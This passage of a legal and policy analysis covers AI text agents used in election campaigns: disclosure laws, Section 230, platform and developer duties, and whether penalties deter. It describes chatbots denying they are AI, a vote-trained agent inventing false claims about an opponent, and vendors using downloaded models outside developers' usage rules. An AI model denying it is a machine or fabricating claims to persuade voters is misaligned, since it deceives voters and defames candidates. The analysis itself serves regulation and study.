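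An opening notice achieves little if the bot later contradicts it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quotes WIRED's test of a Meta chatbot modelled on a celebrity chef. Meta displayed a notice that the messages were AI-generated, but when the tester asked the bot if it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" The bill would have required bots to identify themselves in their first message and to answer truthfully whenever anyone asked. Prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, but a committee held it in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The session ended a year later, and *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) lists no bill on campaign bots among the main AI measures that passed.

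Training an agent to win votes could produce similar denials. If voters are friendlier when they think they are texting a person, an agent that dodges the question of whether it is a machine will score better than one that answers it. A vendor can prevent this by having ordinary software, rather than the model, send a fixed reply.

Most of the newer disclosure laws concern commerce. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes a growing number of state laws that require notices in one-to-one dealings with consumers. Some states may therefore give people a clearer right to know that they are talking to a machine in a sale than in a political campaign. One reason is that the Constitution protects commercial speech less than political speech.

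### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a broader rule, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Under Article 50, the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. In the running example, the provider is normally the vendor, because it puts the agent on the market under its own name. The campaign only uses the agent, so it does not have this duty.

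The rule covers any channel and requires no intent to deceive. It does not apply where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An agent that introduces itself as Maria would not qualify for this exception, even if its vendor argued that nobody expects a human to answer within 30 seconds in any language.

The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, delayed other parts of the Act, including the duties for high-risk systems, but not this rule. It gave providers of generators already on the market until December 2, 2026, to add machine-readable marks to the generators' output. Those marks help software detect AI content but do not directly inform voters.

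| Law | Must someone intend to deceive? | Wording | Sanction | Covers the agent's texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 17941 | Yes | None prescribed, but clear and conspicuous | None in the section; up to $2,500 per violation under general unfair competition law | Doubtful |
| North Dakota, HB 1167 | No | "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" | None in the section itself | No |
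| New Jersey, 2019 act | No | None prescribed, but clear and at the outset | $2,500, rising to $10,000 from the third offence | Arguable |
| New Jersey, A4729 (pending) | No | Must identify generative AI before the content | $6,000, then $12,000 | Yes |
| EU, Article 50 | No | None prescribed, but clear and no later than the first interaction | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Yes |

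There appears to be no public record of a penalty against a campaign under any of these laws. Article 50 is only four months old, but California's law has been in force for more than seven years. This may be partly because voters can't easily sue. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) contrasts the earlier bot laws with a California law on companion chatbots, which lets private people sue.

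### Who paid, and whether AI made the content

The UK requires sponsors of campaign material to identify themselves, but it does not require campaigns to disclose that a bot is speaking. Since November 2023, the Elections Act 2022 has required digital campaign material to carry an "imprint", which gives the name and address of the promoter and of anyone the promoter is acting for. The duty covers paid political advertisements from anyone, and unpaid election material from parties, candidates and registered campaigners. Offenders face a fine. The Act concerns material for the public or a section of it, so it fits a chatbot on a campaign's website better than a private text message, which it may not cover.

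The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied since October 10, 2025, and would probably cover a text agent. It defines political advertising as spreading a message, by any means, on behalf of a political actor or to influence a vote, normally for payment or as part of a campaign. The opening text would need a label that identifies it as a political advertisement, names the sponsor and links to a notice with details such as the amount spent. Whether each reply is a separate advertisement that needs its own label, or one label can cover the conversation, is less clear. Fines can reach 6 percent of the sponsor's annual budget or the vendor's worldwide turnover.

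The regulation requires advertisers to disclose whether an AI system helped choose who received an advertisement, but not whether AI wrote the words.

Its limits on personal data could affect campaign agents more than its labelling requirements do. Online political advertisers may target people only with data they collected directly from those people, and only with explicit consent to its use for political advertising. They may not profile people by political opinion. An agent that changes its arguments when a voter mentions supporting another party may be profiling that voter by political opinion, if text messages count as online advertising.

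Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before its transparency regulation took effect. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. Parties can still publish ordinary posts on both companies' services and hire texting vendors. The regulation may therefore have moved some campaigning from publicly archived advertisements to channels that outsiders can't easily see, although it is too early to know how much.

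Content labels are more common in the United States. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on AI-generated election content and notes that most label requirements apply only in the 90 days before an election. California requires political committees to use the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence," according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. The requirement covers images, audio and video, so an agent that sends only plain text doesn't trigger it.

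### How US courts judge compelled disclosure

American courts usually let governments require political advertisers to identify themselves. In Citizens United v. FEC (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the rules that made advertisers name themselves. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which is milder than strict scrutiny and requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and an important public interest. In this case, that interest was helping voters judge who was speaking to them.

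The Court has been more protective of individuals. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), it overturned a $100 fine on Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

Courts in California and Hawaii rejected requirements to label satire. In the Hawaii case, Judge Park's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) followed X Corp. v. Bonta, a 2024 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for both states. Under that decision, even a pure transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has been more favourable to disclosure. In a 2018 decision that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, it wrote that courts review disclosure rules less strictly than other limits on speech and "routinely" uphold them.

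A bot notice is closer to sponsor identification than to a label on satire, because it takes only one sentence and doesn't ruin a joke. The most useful precedent may be Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), which concerned paid charity fundraisers. The Supreme Court struck down a rule that made them tell donors how much of the money raised had reached the charities, but it added that a state could make them disclose their professional status. Telling a voter "I'm a machine" is much like telling a donor "I'm paid to call you". Counterspeech is a poor substitute for the notice, because the opponent isn't in the conversation to point out that a bot is writing.

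The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to AB 410, arguing that requiring a notice from every bot, deceptive or not, serves no significant interest. The Assembly committee called this debatable and pointed out that the bill applied regardless of what a bot talked about. The same can't be said of New Jersey's laws, which apply only to certain subjects, including elections. A disclosure rule may thus be too broad if it covers all bots and too selective if it covers only election bots. Bans on false campaign statements face the same problem, but it should matter less for a notice requirement, which doesn't prevent anyone from making an argument.

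The committee also argued that a generative bot's output is only weakly connected to human expression. But a campaign agent conveys its client's message, so a court would probably treat the notice as compelled political speech. A short notice on bulk campaign messages would still have a good chance of being upheld in most of the country, though a lower chance in the Ninth Circuit. No court appears to have ruled on whether either state's bot law is constitutional.

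### Whether labels change belief or persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was or how accurate people thought it was.

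A similar result holds for conversations. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought it was a human expert. The conversations weakened belief in the theory about equally in both groups. In the *Nature* experiments on candidates, participants also knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and their preferences still shifted.

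Labels on news have more effect, but they don't help people distinguish true claims from false ones. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when they were true or written by a person (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*). Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

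The largest effect of disclosure comes from a field experiment in sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied calls from a Chinese financial company to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't disclose it was a machine sold as much as skilled workers. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 percent, as customers became curt and judged it less knowledgeable. Purchases fell less when it disclosed later, which helps explain why New Jersey and the EU require early notice.

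These results are compatible if a notice mainly affects whether people engage. Participants in the survey experiments had agreed to read or talk, while the Chinese customers could hang up, just as voters can ignore a text. The sales study is old and involved voice calls about loans, so the size of the effect may differ for campaign texts. But some people in the texting industry expect a similar effect. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly and thinks it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters, told Javaid that a disclaimer would make the practice "a lot better" but "defeats the purpose of what everybody started out doing".

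Disclosure may therefore hurt honest campaigns. Brennen, Lake and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, where content labels lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who ran the advertisement. If only scrupulous campaigns comply with an unenforced rule, the others gain an advantage.

Naming an agent's sponsor might reduce its persuasiveness more than revealing that it is a machine. People are less persuaded by a model they see as politically biased, and a voter learns more about bias from "I work for the Lopez campaign" than from "I'm an AI."

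### A false statement with a notice on it

Suppose the agent opens every conversation with "I'm an AI assistant, and the Lopez campaign pays for me." The notice is true and complies with New Jersey's bot law. The agent then tells a voter that the polls are open on Wednesday (statement C). A voter who believes this will miss the election despite the notice. The notice doesn't make statements A and B any more accurate either. It identifies the speaker but doesn't help the voter recognize which of the speaker's claims are wrong.

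The notice could still reduce the number of people who receive a falsehood. If it put off four voters in five, the agent would hold 4,000 conversations instead of 20,000. At a rate of one conversation in a hundred, 40 voters would receive statement B instead of 200. The error rate would stay the same, and the campaign could get back to 20,000 conversations by texting five times as many people.

Supporters of disclosure reply that it makes scrutiny and counterspeech possible. A voter who knows that a machine is answering may check the polling day on an official website. This is plausible for C, which takes a minute to check, but less so for A and B, because people are bad at telling when a chatbot has made something up.

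The reply is more convincing for journalists and opponents than for individual voters. Once they know that a campaign uses an agent, they can text it and save the answers. If statement B appears at random in one conversation in a hundred, a tester who holds 300 conversations has about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Leading questions might bring it out sooner. A sponsor's name in the same text also helps an opponent prove whose agent sent it. But testers need a phone number that the agent answers, and none of the bot laws requires a campaign to publish one or to let outsiders test the system.

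A notice can also help the campaign in court. The campaign could argue, as OpenAI did in the Walters case, that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, because voters who knew they were texting with an AI should have doubted statement B. Ayres and Balkin would reject that defence. The duties in New Jersey's bot law add to those under other laws, so a campaign that gives the notice is still subject to defamation law. But the bot law doesn't stop a judge from considering the notice when deciding what a reasonable voter would have believed.

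## Duties of platforms, carriers and model developers

Disclosure rules don't stop an agent from making false statements, so an opponent might prefer to bring claims against the large companies whose services the agent depends on, because they are few, solvent and easy to find. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks many such claims. The European Union and Brazil instead require some of these companies to reduce the risks before anyone sues.

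### How Section 230 works

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. Suppose a supporter posts statement B on Facebook, falsely claiming that prosecutors investigated the opponent for fraud. The opponent can sue the supporter for defamation, but she can't sue Meta, even if it leaves the post up after she tells it the claim is false.

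X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) sets out the test that the Ninth Circuit uses. Section 230 blocks a claim under state law if all three parts are met:

1. The defendant provides an "interactive computer service", such as a social network.
2. The claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied the information.

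The third part matters most for AI. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information, so a company can lose its protection if it helps write a statement it hosts. Section 230 doesn't limit federal criminal law, so it wouldn't stop a federal prosecution over statement C, the false voting day.

Ordinary users have the same protection, but not for words they add themselves. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes two cases in which Missouri state senators reposted a false statement that an illegal immigrant had carried out a shooting at a Kansas City parade. A federal court let the claims against both senators proceed because each had added a comment.

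### California's AB 2655

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to act against election deepfakes. They had to let users report fabricated audio or video of candidates and officials, answer each report within 36 hours, and remove or label what the law covered. If a platform refused, the person depicted could sue to make it comply.

On August 5, 2025, Judge Mendez, who also struck down the companion law AB 2839, held that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. According to X Corp.'s brief, Mendez reasoned that removing posts is something publishers do and that adding a label resembles editing, so a law that penalises a platform for doing neither treats it as the publisher. Mendez also doubted that platforms could comply. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 elections, and no platform can know everything each of them has or hasn't said.

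The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) protects only X and the video platform Rumble. California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 covers, so there is probably nobody left to enforce it against. The court did not decide whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. Spoto (2025) reports in *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* that the state had defended it as a law against unprotected lies that cause "specific tangible harms".

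California appealed in September 2025, and the parties filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled yet. The state makes three arguments:

- AB 2655 leaves platforms no choice about what to remove, so it doesn't treat them as publishers, who do choose.
- Platforms have to respond to reports but don't have to monitor everything that users post.
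- The duty is simply to obey a statute.

X replies that Section 230 prevents states from taking away a publisher's choice, and that the third argument would exempt every state law from Section 230. California's second argument is better, because some Ninth Circuit decisions emphasise monitoring. But others expressly protect decisions to "remove" users' posts, so California will probably lose.

Even if California won, AB 2655 would not apply to the running example, because the law covers audio and visual media on large platforms, and the agent sends plain text to voters' phones.

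### The Minnesota challenge

X also sued over Minnesota's deepfake law, and reports differ on which claim Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* says it was the claim that Section 230 overrides the law, while FindLaw says it was a Fourteenth Amendment claim. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* supports MediaPost's account. It reports that in July 2025 the court had put X's constitutional claims on hold and let only the Section 230 claim go forward.

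X's Section 230 claim failed for lack of standing, according to the order of December 2, 2025, which Goldman quotes at length in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*. X had not shown that the law threatened it, so Provinzino did not decide whether Section 230 overrides the law.

X described itself as largely uninvolved in what its users post. The law requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, and X's lawyer admitted at the hearing that the company's filings showed no such intent. Provinzino also found no showing that X spread deepfakes "knowingly or with reckless disregard". That standard is harder for a prosecutor to meet than the one in the law's original 2023 text, which also covered anyone who reasonably should have known.

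California's law gave platforms duties of their own, so they could challenge it immediately. Minnesota's law applies to a platform only if the platform shares the user's purpose, which it almost never will. For example, a candidate who reports a fabricated clip of herself to X may be able to prove that X knew about the clip, but not that X wanted to hurt her.

### When the model writes the statement

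Section 230 protects a company that passes on someone else's words, and it is disputed whether it also protects one whose AI wrote them.

The argument for Section 230 protection is that a model is a neutral tool that responds to users' requests with patterns learned from other people's writing. The law firm Crowell & Moring defended this view in *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, citing Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for recommending terrorist content through an algorithm that was "agnostic" about what it recommended. But the Court decided the case under an anti-terrorism statute, not Section 230, and the algorithm only selected posts that users had written. In a later article, the firm warned that features that create new output may lose their protection.

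The argument against protection starts from the words "in whole or in part". If no human wrote statement B, the model's output is its only source. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that Section 230 should not apply if a claimant can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot published it. It also cites Volokh's point that people are liable for defamation even though they, too, make sentences by rearranging words they have read or heard. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that it doesn't protect AI companies in this situation, according to Reason. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch said that AI can produce content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" other content, and suggested that Section 230 would not protect it (GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*).

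A court might hold that Section 230 protects a platform when it spreads an advertiser's false statements, but not when its AI tool writes them. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares two rulings of March 24, 2026, on Facebook advertisements for fraudulent share schemes. In Suddeth v. Meta, the victims complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and Judge Richard Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In Bouck v. Meta, the victims said that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text. Seeborg let that case continue because, although the scammers had prompted the tool, "that language is still the creation of Meta".

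Bouck has limited authority. It is a trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and in June Seeborg dismissed the case because a federal securities law barred the claims. But it fits a trend of courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). The Munich court took a similar view under German law when it ruled against Google over its AI search summaries, treating them as Google's own content, according to Techdirt's *liability*.

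Congress could settle the question, but a Senate bill to deny AI companies this protection failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected, Fortune (2025) reports.

If other courts follow Bouck, the vendor's protection under Section 230 will depend on how it built the agent. A vendor that only sends answers written by the campaign can argue that another party supplied the words. In the running example, the agent, not the campaign, produced the statement about a fraud investigation, so the vendor has little claim to protection. The voter's question, "Wasn't she in trouble for fraud?", doesn't help the vendor much, because it raised only a suspicion and the agent added the prosecutors and the date. Section 230 would therefore favour agents whose wording a campaign can check in advance.

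Bouck also bears on whether a company can know about a statement that no employee has read. Meta argued that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg refused to let Meta plead ignorance on the ground that it had "tasked some software program with doing the first pass". Goldman considers this a superficial answer to a hard question. The claim was for aiding fraud, so the ruling does not relax the actual malice standard that a candidate must meet to prove defamation.

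If a trial court rejects a vendor's Section 230 defense, the vendor may have to defend the whole case before it can appeal. In *CA v. Meta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that companies can't immediately appeal a denial of Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services large and small will face long and costly lawsuits over what their users say. A small texting vendor might settle a weak claim to avoid such a lawsuit.

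### Phone carriers

The running example uses text messages, so the carrier is the only intermediary that certainly handles statements A, B and C. It is very unlikely to be liable for them. American courts have long treated telephone companies as conduits rather than publishers, and Section 230 probably also protects them. But one federal court in Rhode Island reasoned that Tip411, a service that passes anonymous tips to the police, falls outside Section 230 because a passive service that reviews nothing is not a publisher. Goldman calls this clearly wrong, because the statute expressly includes companies that provide internet access.

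Carriers are free to block text messages because the FCC classified ordinary text messaging as an information service in 2018. When political senders register under the 10DLC scheme, the nonprofit Campaign Verify confirms that they are the committees they claim to be. Registration can stop an agent from posing as the opponent's campaign. Investigators can also use it to find out whom to question, much as they used Lingo Telecom's customer records to find the Biden robocall's author.

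Registration and filtering don't check whether a message is true. Spam filters flag suspicious links and identical text sent many times, so 200 differently worded versions of statement B could pass. To recognise statement A as false, a carrier would also need the legislature's voting record, and few people would want a phone company to block political messages based on its own reading of that record. Statement C suits a carrier's filter better because the polling date is public and the same for everyone, but the filter would still have to distinguish "You can still vote on Wednesday" from "You can't vote on Wednesday". Carriers also can't read messages sent through encrypted apps.

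### Risk duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess each year whether their services could harm "civic discourse and electoral processes" and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act largely lets platforms choose which measures to take, which limits the danger that officials will decide which political claims are true. AB 2655, by contrast, specifies election-related posts that platforms must remove.

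The Commission has been slow to enforce the Act. In December 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok over the platform's handling of risks to Romania's presidential election. A year later it issued its first fine under the Act, ordering X to pay €120 million for misleading verification marks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. By the end of 2025 it had not fined any company for failing to reduce a risk to an election.

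The Act's platform rules cover content that a service makes available to the public. They generally do not cover private messages to people the sender selects. The rules would therefore apply to the agent's 20,000 conversations only if voters posted screenshots or the campaign also ran the agent on a large platform.

The EU's AI Act regulates the agent itself. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election" or how people vote, which covers an agent that argues with voters. The list excludes systems whose output voters don't directly encounter, such as software for planning canvassing routes or other campaign logistics.

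The exception is less clear for training. A vendor may use one model to talk to voters and another to score its messages. Considered separately, the scoring model looks like a back-office tool because voters never see the scores, but it determines what the agent learns to say. Regulators could address this by treating both models as parts of one system.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, keep logs, enable human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. As with Article 50, the provider is normally the vendor, but a campaign that adapted a general chatbot itself could become the provider. "Accuracy" mainly means how well a system performs its task, and a vendor might claim that the task is persuasion, so the duty to manage risks is a better basis for requiring providers to test whether the agent makes false statements. The logs would also preserve evidence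 of what the agent told each voter, though the Act gives regulators, not the campaign's opponent, a right to see them.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, which is after the French presidential election that spring. Until then, Article 50 requires the vendor to notify people that they are dealing with a bot, and Regulation 2024/900 governs the advertising label and the use of voters' data.

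The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" of large populations as one of those risks. This could lead a developer to measure how persuasive and accurate its model is before release. The duty wouldn't apply to a vendor that trains a small model such as Qwen3-8B, which is far below the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

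### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court both writes detailed campaign rules and judges election cases. Its Resolution 23.732 of February 2024 added AI to its standing rules on campaign advertising. The main provisions cover several parties at once:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Labels | Campaigns must state clearly that AI made or altered the content, and which technology they used |
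| Chatbots | Campaigns may use them with such a notice, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person |
| Deepfakes | Campaigns may not use synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidate, even with that person's consent |
| False content | Campaigns may not use fabricated or manipulated content to spread plainly untrue facts that could damage the election |
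| Platforms | They share liability if they fail to remove certain material immediately, including unlabelled AI content and plainly false claims about the voting system |

A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or, after winning, their office.

The chatbot rule applies to the running example more directly than any American law does. Under it, an agent could introduce itself as the campaign's AI assistant but not write "Hi, it's Maria." The rule on false content may cover statements A, B and C, although a campaign could argue that an invented sentence in an ordinary text is not "fabricated content" as the court meant it.

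The court's older ban on mass messaging through instant messaging apps without the recipient's consent might stop the agent before it said anything false. The ban covers variations of the same content, so rewording each message does not avoid it. It restricts how many people a campaign can reach, and nobody has to judge whether the messages are true. But it also blocks accurate messages, which hurts a little-known candidate who has no other cheap way to reach voters.

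The platform rule works faster than a complaint and court order, but it encourages companies to remove lawful criticism when they are unsure whether it is lawful. Mendez made the same objection to AB 2655. Platforms also can't remove content they have no access to, including the agent's private conversations.

### Developers' own rules

Few laws anywhere hold developers of general models responsible for political falsehoods, so developers set most of the limits on their products themselves.

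| Developer | Rule relevant to a campaign agent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (October 2025 policy) | No political campaigning, election interference or discouraging people from voting |
| Anthropic (September 2025 policy) | No deception or disruption of democratic processes, and no voter or campaign targeting; other political content is allowed |
| Google | No impersonation or misleading claims about democratic processes with intent to deceive; no general ban on campaigning |
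| Meta (Llama models) | No deliberate deception, defamation or passing off of output as human-written |

OpenAI's rule would cover the whole agent, including its accurate messages. Google's and Meta's rules depend largely on intent, and nobody in the running example intended to deceive voters.

These rules have had some effect. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the account of Delphi, a startup that had built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. OpenAI's system also rejected El and Zou's attempt to train one of its models on elections. But the Washington Post found in September 2026 that campaigns use AI companies' tools despite the restrictions. Developers can more easily detect a bot that calls itself Dean Phillips than a consultant who asks for "a friendly message about veterans' health care".

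A usage policy is only a contract between the developer and its customer. An opposing candidate can report a breach but can't enforce the policy, and the developer can change the policy before the next election. If all major developers banned campaigning, they would be deciding how candidates may speak, without the judicial review that a state ban would face.

A legislature could impose a duty on developers directly. Minnesota did so in May 2026 for AI tools that create fake nude images, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued. In September a federal court refused to suspend the law during the case, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The passages quoted from the ruling are about the public interest and xAI's delay in suing, so they don't establish that the law is valid. The case would also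 be of limited use as a precedent for campaign agents, because xAI did not dispute the state's interest in stopping such images, while any developer would dispute a general duty to prevent false political claims.

A narrower duty, such as making models take polling dates from an official source, would have a better chance. It would deal with statement C without affecting political argument. A vendor running its own copy of the model could still override the developer's safeguard.

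### What the agent can bypass

The table shows what each duty could catch if the agent operated where the duty applies.

| Duty | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2655, if California wins its appeal | A fabricated clip of the opponent on a large platform | All four test statements as text |
| Carrier registration and blocking | An unregistered sender, or one posing as another campaign | A, B and C from a registered campaign |
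| Digital Services Act | Copies of A, B and C that spread on very large platforms | Private texts |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Missing tests and logs, whatever channel the agent uses | A vendor outside the EU that regulators can't reach |
| Brazil's rules | Mass messages without consent, a missing AI notice, false claims on platforms | Private conversations that nobody reports |
| OpenAI's policy | The whole agent, if OpenAI notices it | Agents that run on other models |

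Statement D, the harsh opinion, is missing from the middle column except where a rule covers the agent whatever it says.

Vendors can avoid most of these companies without trying to evade the law. Texting is a cheap way to reach voters without using social platforms, and a downloaded model, which runs without the developer's involvement, can be cheaper than the developer's paid service. Of the two models that El and Zou trained, Llama comes with Meta's usage rules, but Meta can't see who breaks them. Qwen3-8B's licence has no comparable rules.

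An American vendor that combines the two depends on only one of the companies discussed here, the carrier. The carrier can identify the sender and cut off its number, but it lacks the records to recognise statement B as false and has no legal duty to look for it.

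## Whether penalties can restrain an agent trained for votes

Few of the companies involved with a campaign agent have a duty to check what it tells voters. The main legal restraint left is the threat of a penalty against the campaign or the vendor, which works only if the penalty, on average, outweighs the benefit of the falsehood.

The standard version of this idea comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economic essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. The expected utility of an offence is:

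EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y)

Here *Y* is the gain from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment expressed in money, and *U* the value the offender places on each outcome. For an offender who cares only about average results, the formula reduces to *Y* − *pf*. Such an offender therefore expects to benefit whenever the gain exceeds the probability of conviction times the punishment.

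### A fine and a lost seat

Suppose winning the seat is worth $1 million to the campaign, and the final margin is equally likely to fall anywhere from a 5,000-vote loss to a 5,000-vote win. Statement B, the false claim that prosecutors investigated the opponent for fraud, reaches 200 voters and improves the margin by 10 votes. That raises the chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1,000. These numbers are invented, and 10 votes is a high estimate, since experiments with real people have not found false claims more persuasive than true ones.

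| Penalty | Chance that it follows | Average cost to the campaign | Does B pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 fine | 1% | $50 | Yes |
| $5,000 fine | 20% | $1,000 | It breaks even |
| Loss of the seat, in an even race | 1% | About $5,000 | No |
| Loss of the seat, for a candidate with a 5% chance of winning | 1% | About $500 | Yes, if B still adds 0.1 points |

British candidates can lose the seat, which is a much stronger deterrent than the fine. This penalty also rises in proportion to the value of the seat, as does the gain from B, while the fine stays at $5,000. But it does little to deter a candidate who expects to lose anyway.

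Nobody at the campaign chose to send B, so the calculation applies to the decision to pay for checks. Suppose a filter that would stop B costs $2,000. A campaign facing the fine would save $50 in fines on average and give up $1,000 worth of votes, so it wouldn't buy the filter. In an even race, a campaign that could lose the seat as a penalty would buy it.

A legislature could instead raise the fine to more than $100,000. Becker's model makes this look attractive, because collecting fines costs little while detection takes staff. But Becker also notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. In elections, there is also the problem that a committee with $20,000 left can't pay more than that, and a fine large enough to offset a 1 percent chance of detection would frighten campaigns that make honest mistakes.

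### Why so few falsehoods would lead to a penalty

A 1 percent chance of a fine is plausible even for a statement that reaches 200 people. Suppose that one recipient in a thousand tells the opponent about B. She then has about an 18 percent chance of hearing of it. If one complaint in five succeeds, roughly the rate in South Australia and under Ohio's old law, and three in ten successful complaints lead to a fine, the overall chance of a fine is 1.1 percent. If ten times as many recipients tell her, the chance rises to about 5 percent, and the average fine of $260 is still well below the gain. For a falsehood that the agent invents for a single voter, the chance is close to zero.

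Voters who believe a falsehood have little reason to report it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. In the first experiment, people the chatbot had talked into a theory came to trust AI more. They also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger than did people it had talked out of one.

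The vendor's logs would record every copy of B and who received it. In the United States, however, an opponent can usually demand the logs only after filing a lawsuit, and she needs at least one copy of B to have a credible claim.

Complaints are also an unreliable guide to who is lying. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online market where AI sellers wrote product listings and the platform could punish them only on the basis of customer complaints. A flat penalty reduced honest sellers' sales by 9 percent, because satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake. A better rule ignored complaints up to a margin above the normal rate of mistakes, but such a rule fails when mistaken complaints are common. If 20 percent of satisfied customers complain and the platform allows one and a half times that rate, it tolerates complaints from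 30 percent of customers. If only 30 percent of deceived customers complain, a seller can then lie to all of them without penalty. Election complaints are probably even less reliable, because rivals also benefit from complaining about true statements.

Even a successful complaint may come too late. The only complaint about misleading advertising that the ACT upheld in 2024 took 17 days to produce a retraction. Suppose the agent spreads its 20,000 conversations evenly over three weeks and the opponent complains at the end of the fourth day. A retraction 17 days later would come at the end of the campaign, after the agent had sent about 160 more copies of B. A court that met Poland's 24-hour deadline could limit the additional copies to about ten, provided the vendor could stop the agent from making the claim.

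### Adding the penalty to the training score

A fine affects the model only if somebody changes the model or its instructions. In the market simulation, lower ratings and lost sales alone barely changed how much the sellers fabricated. Fabrication fell sharply when the software also sent the seller a note after each drop in rating, telling it to reconsider its recent behaviour.

A vendor that trains its agent for votes can build the penalty into the score. Training would then look for the settings θ that maximise

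J(θ) = E[V(m) − λD(m)]

where *m* is a message, V(m) is the number of votes it wins, and D(m) is 1 if a checker flags the message as false and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how many votes a flagged falsehood costs. The table applies this to four possible messages, with invented figures for the votes each would win per 100 conversations. It assumes that the checker catches B half the time and correctly passes the others.

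| Message | Votes won | Score without a penalty | Score with λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement B | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
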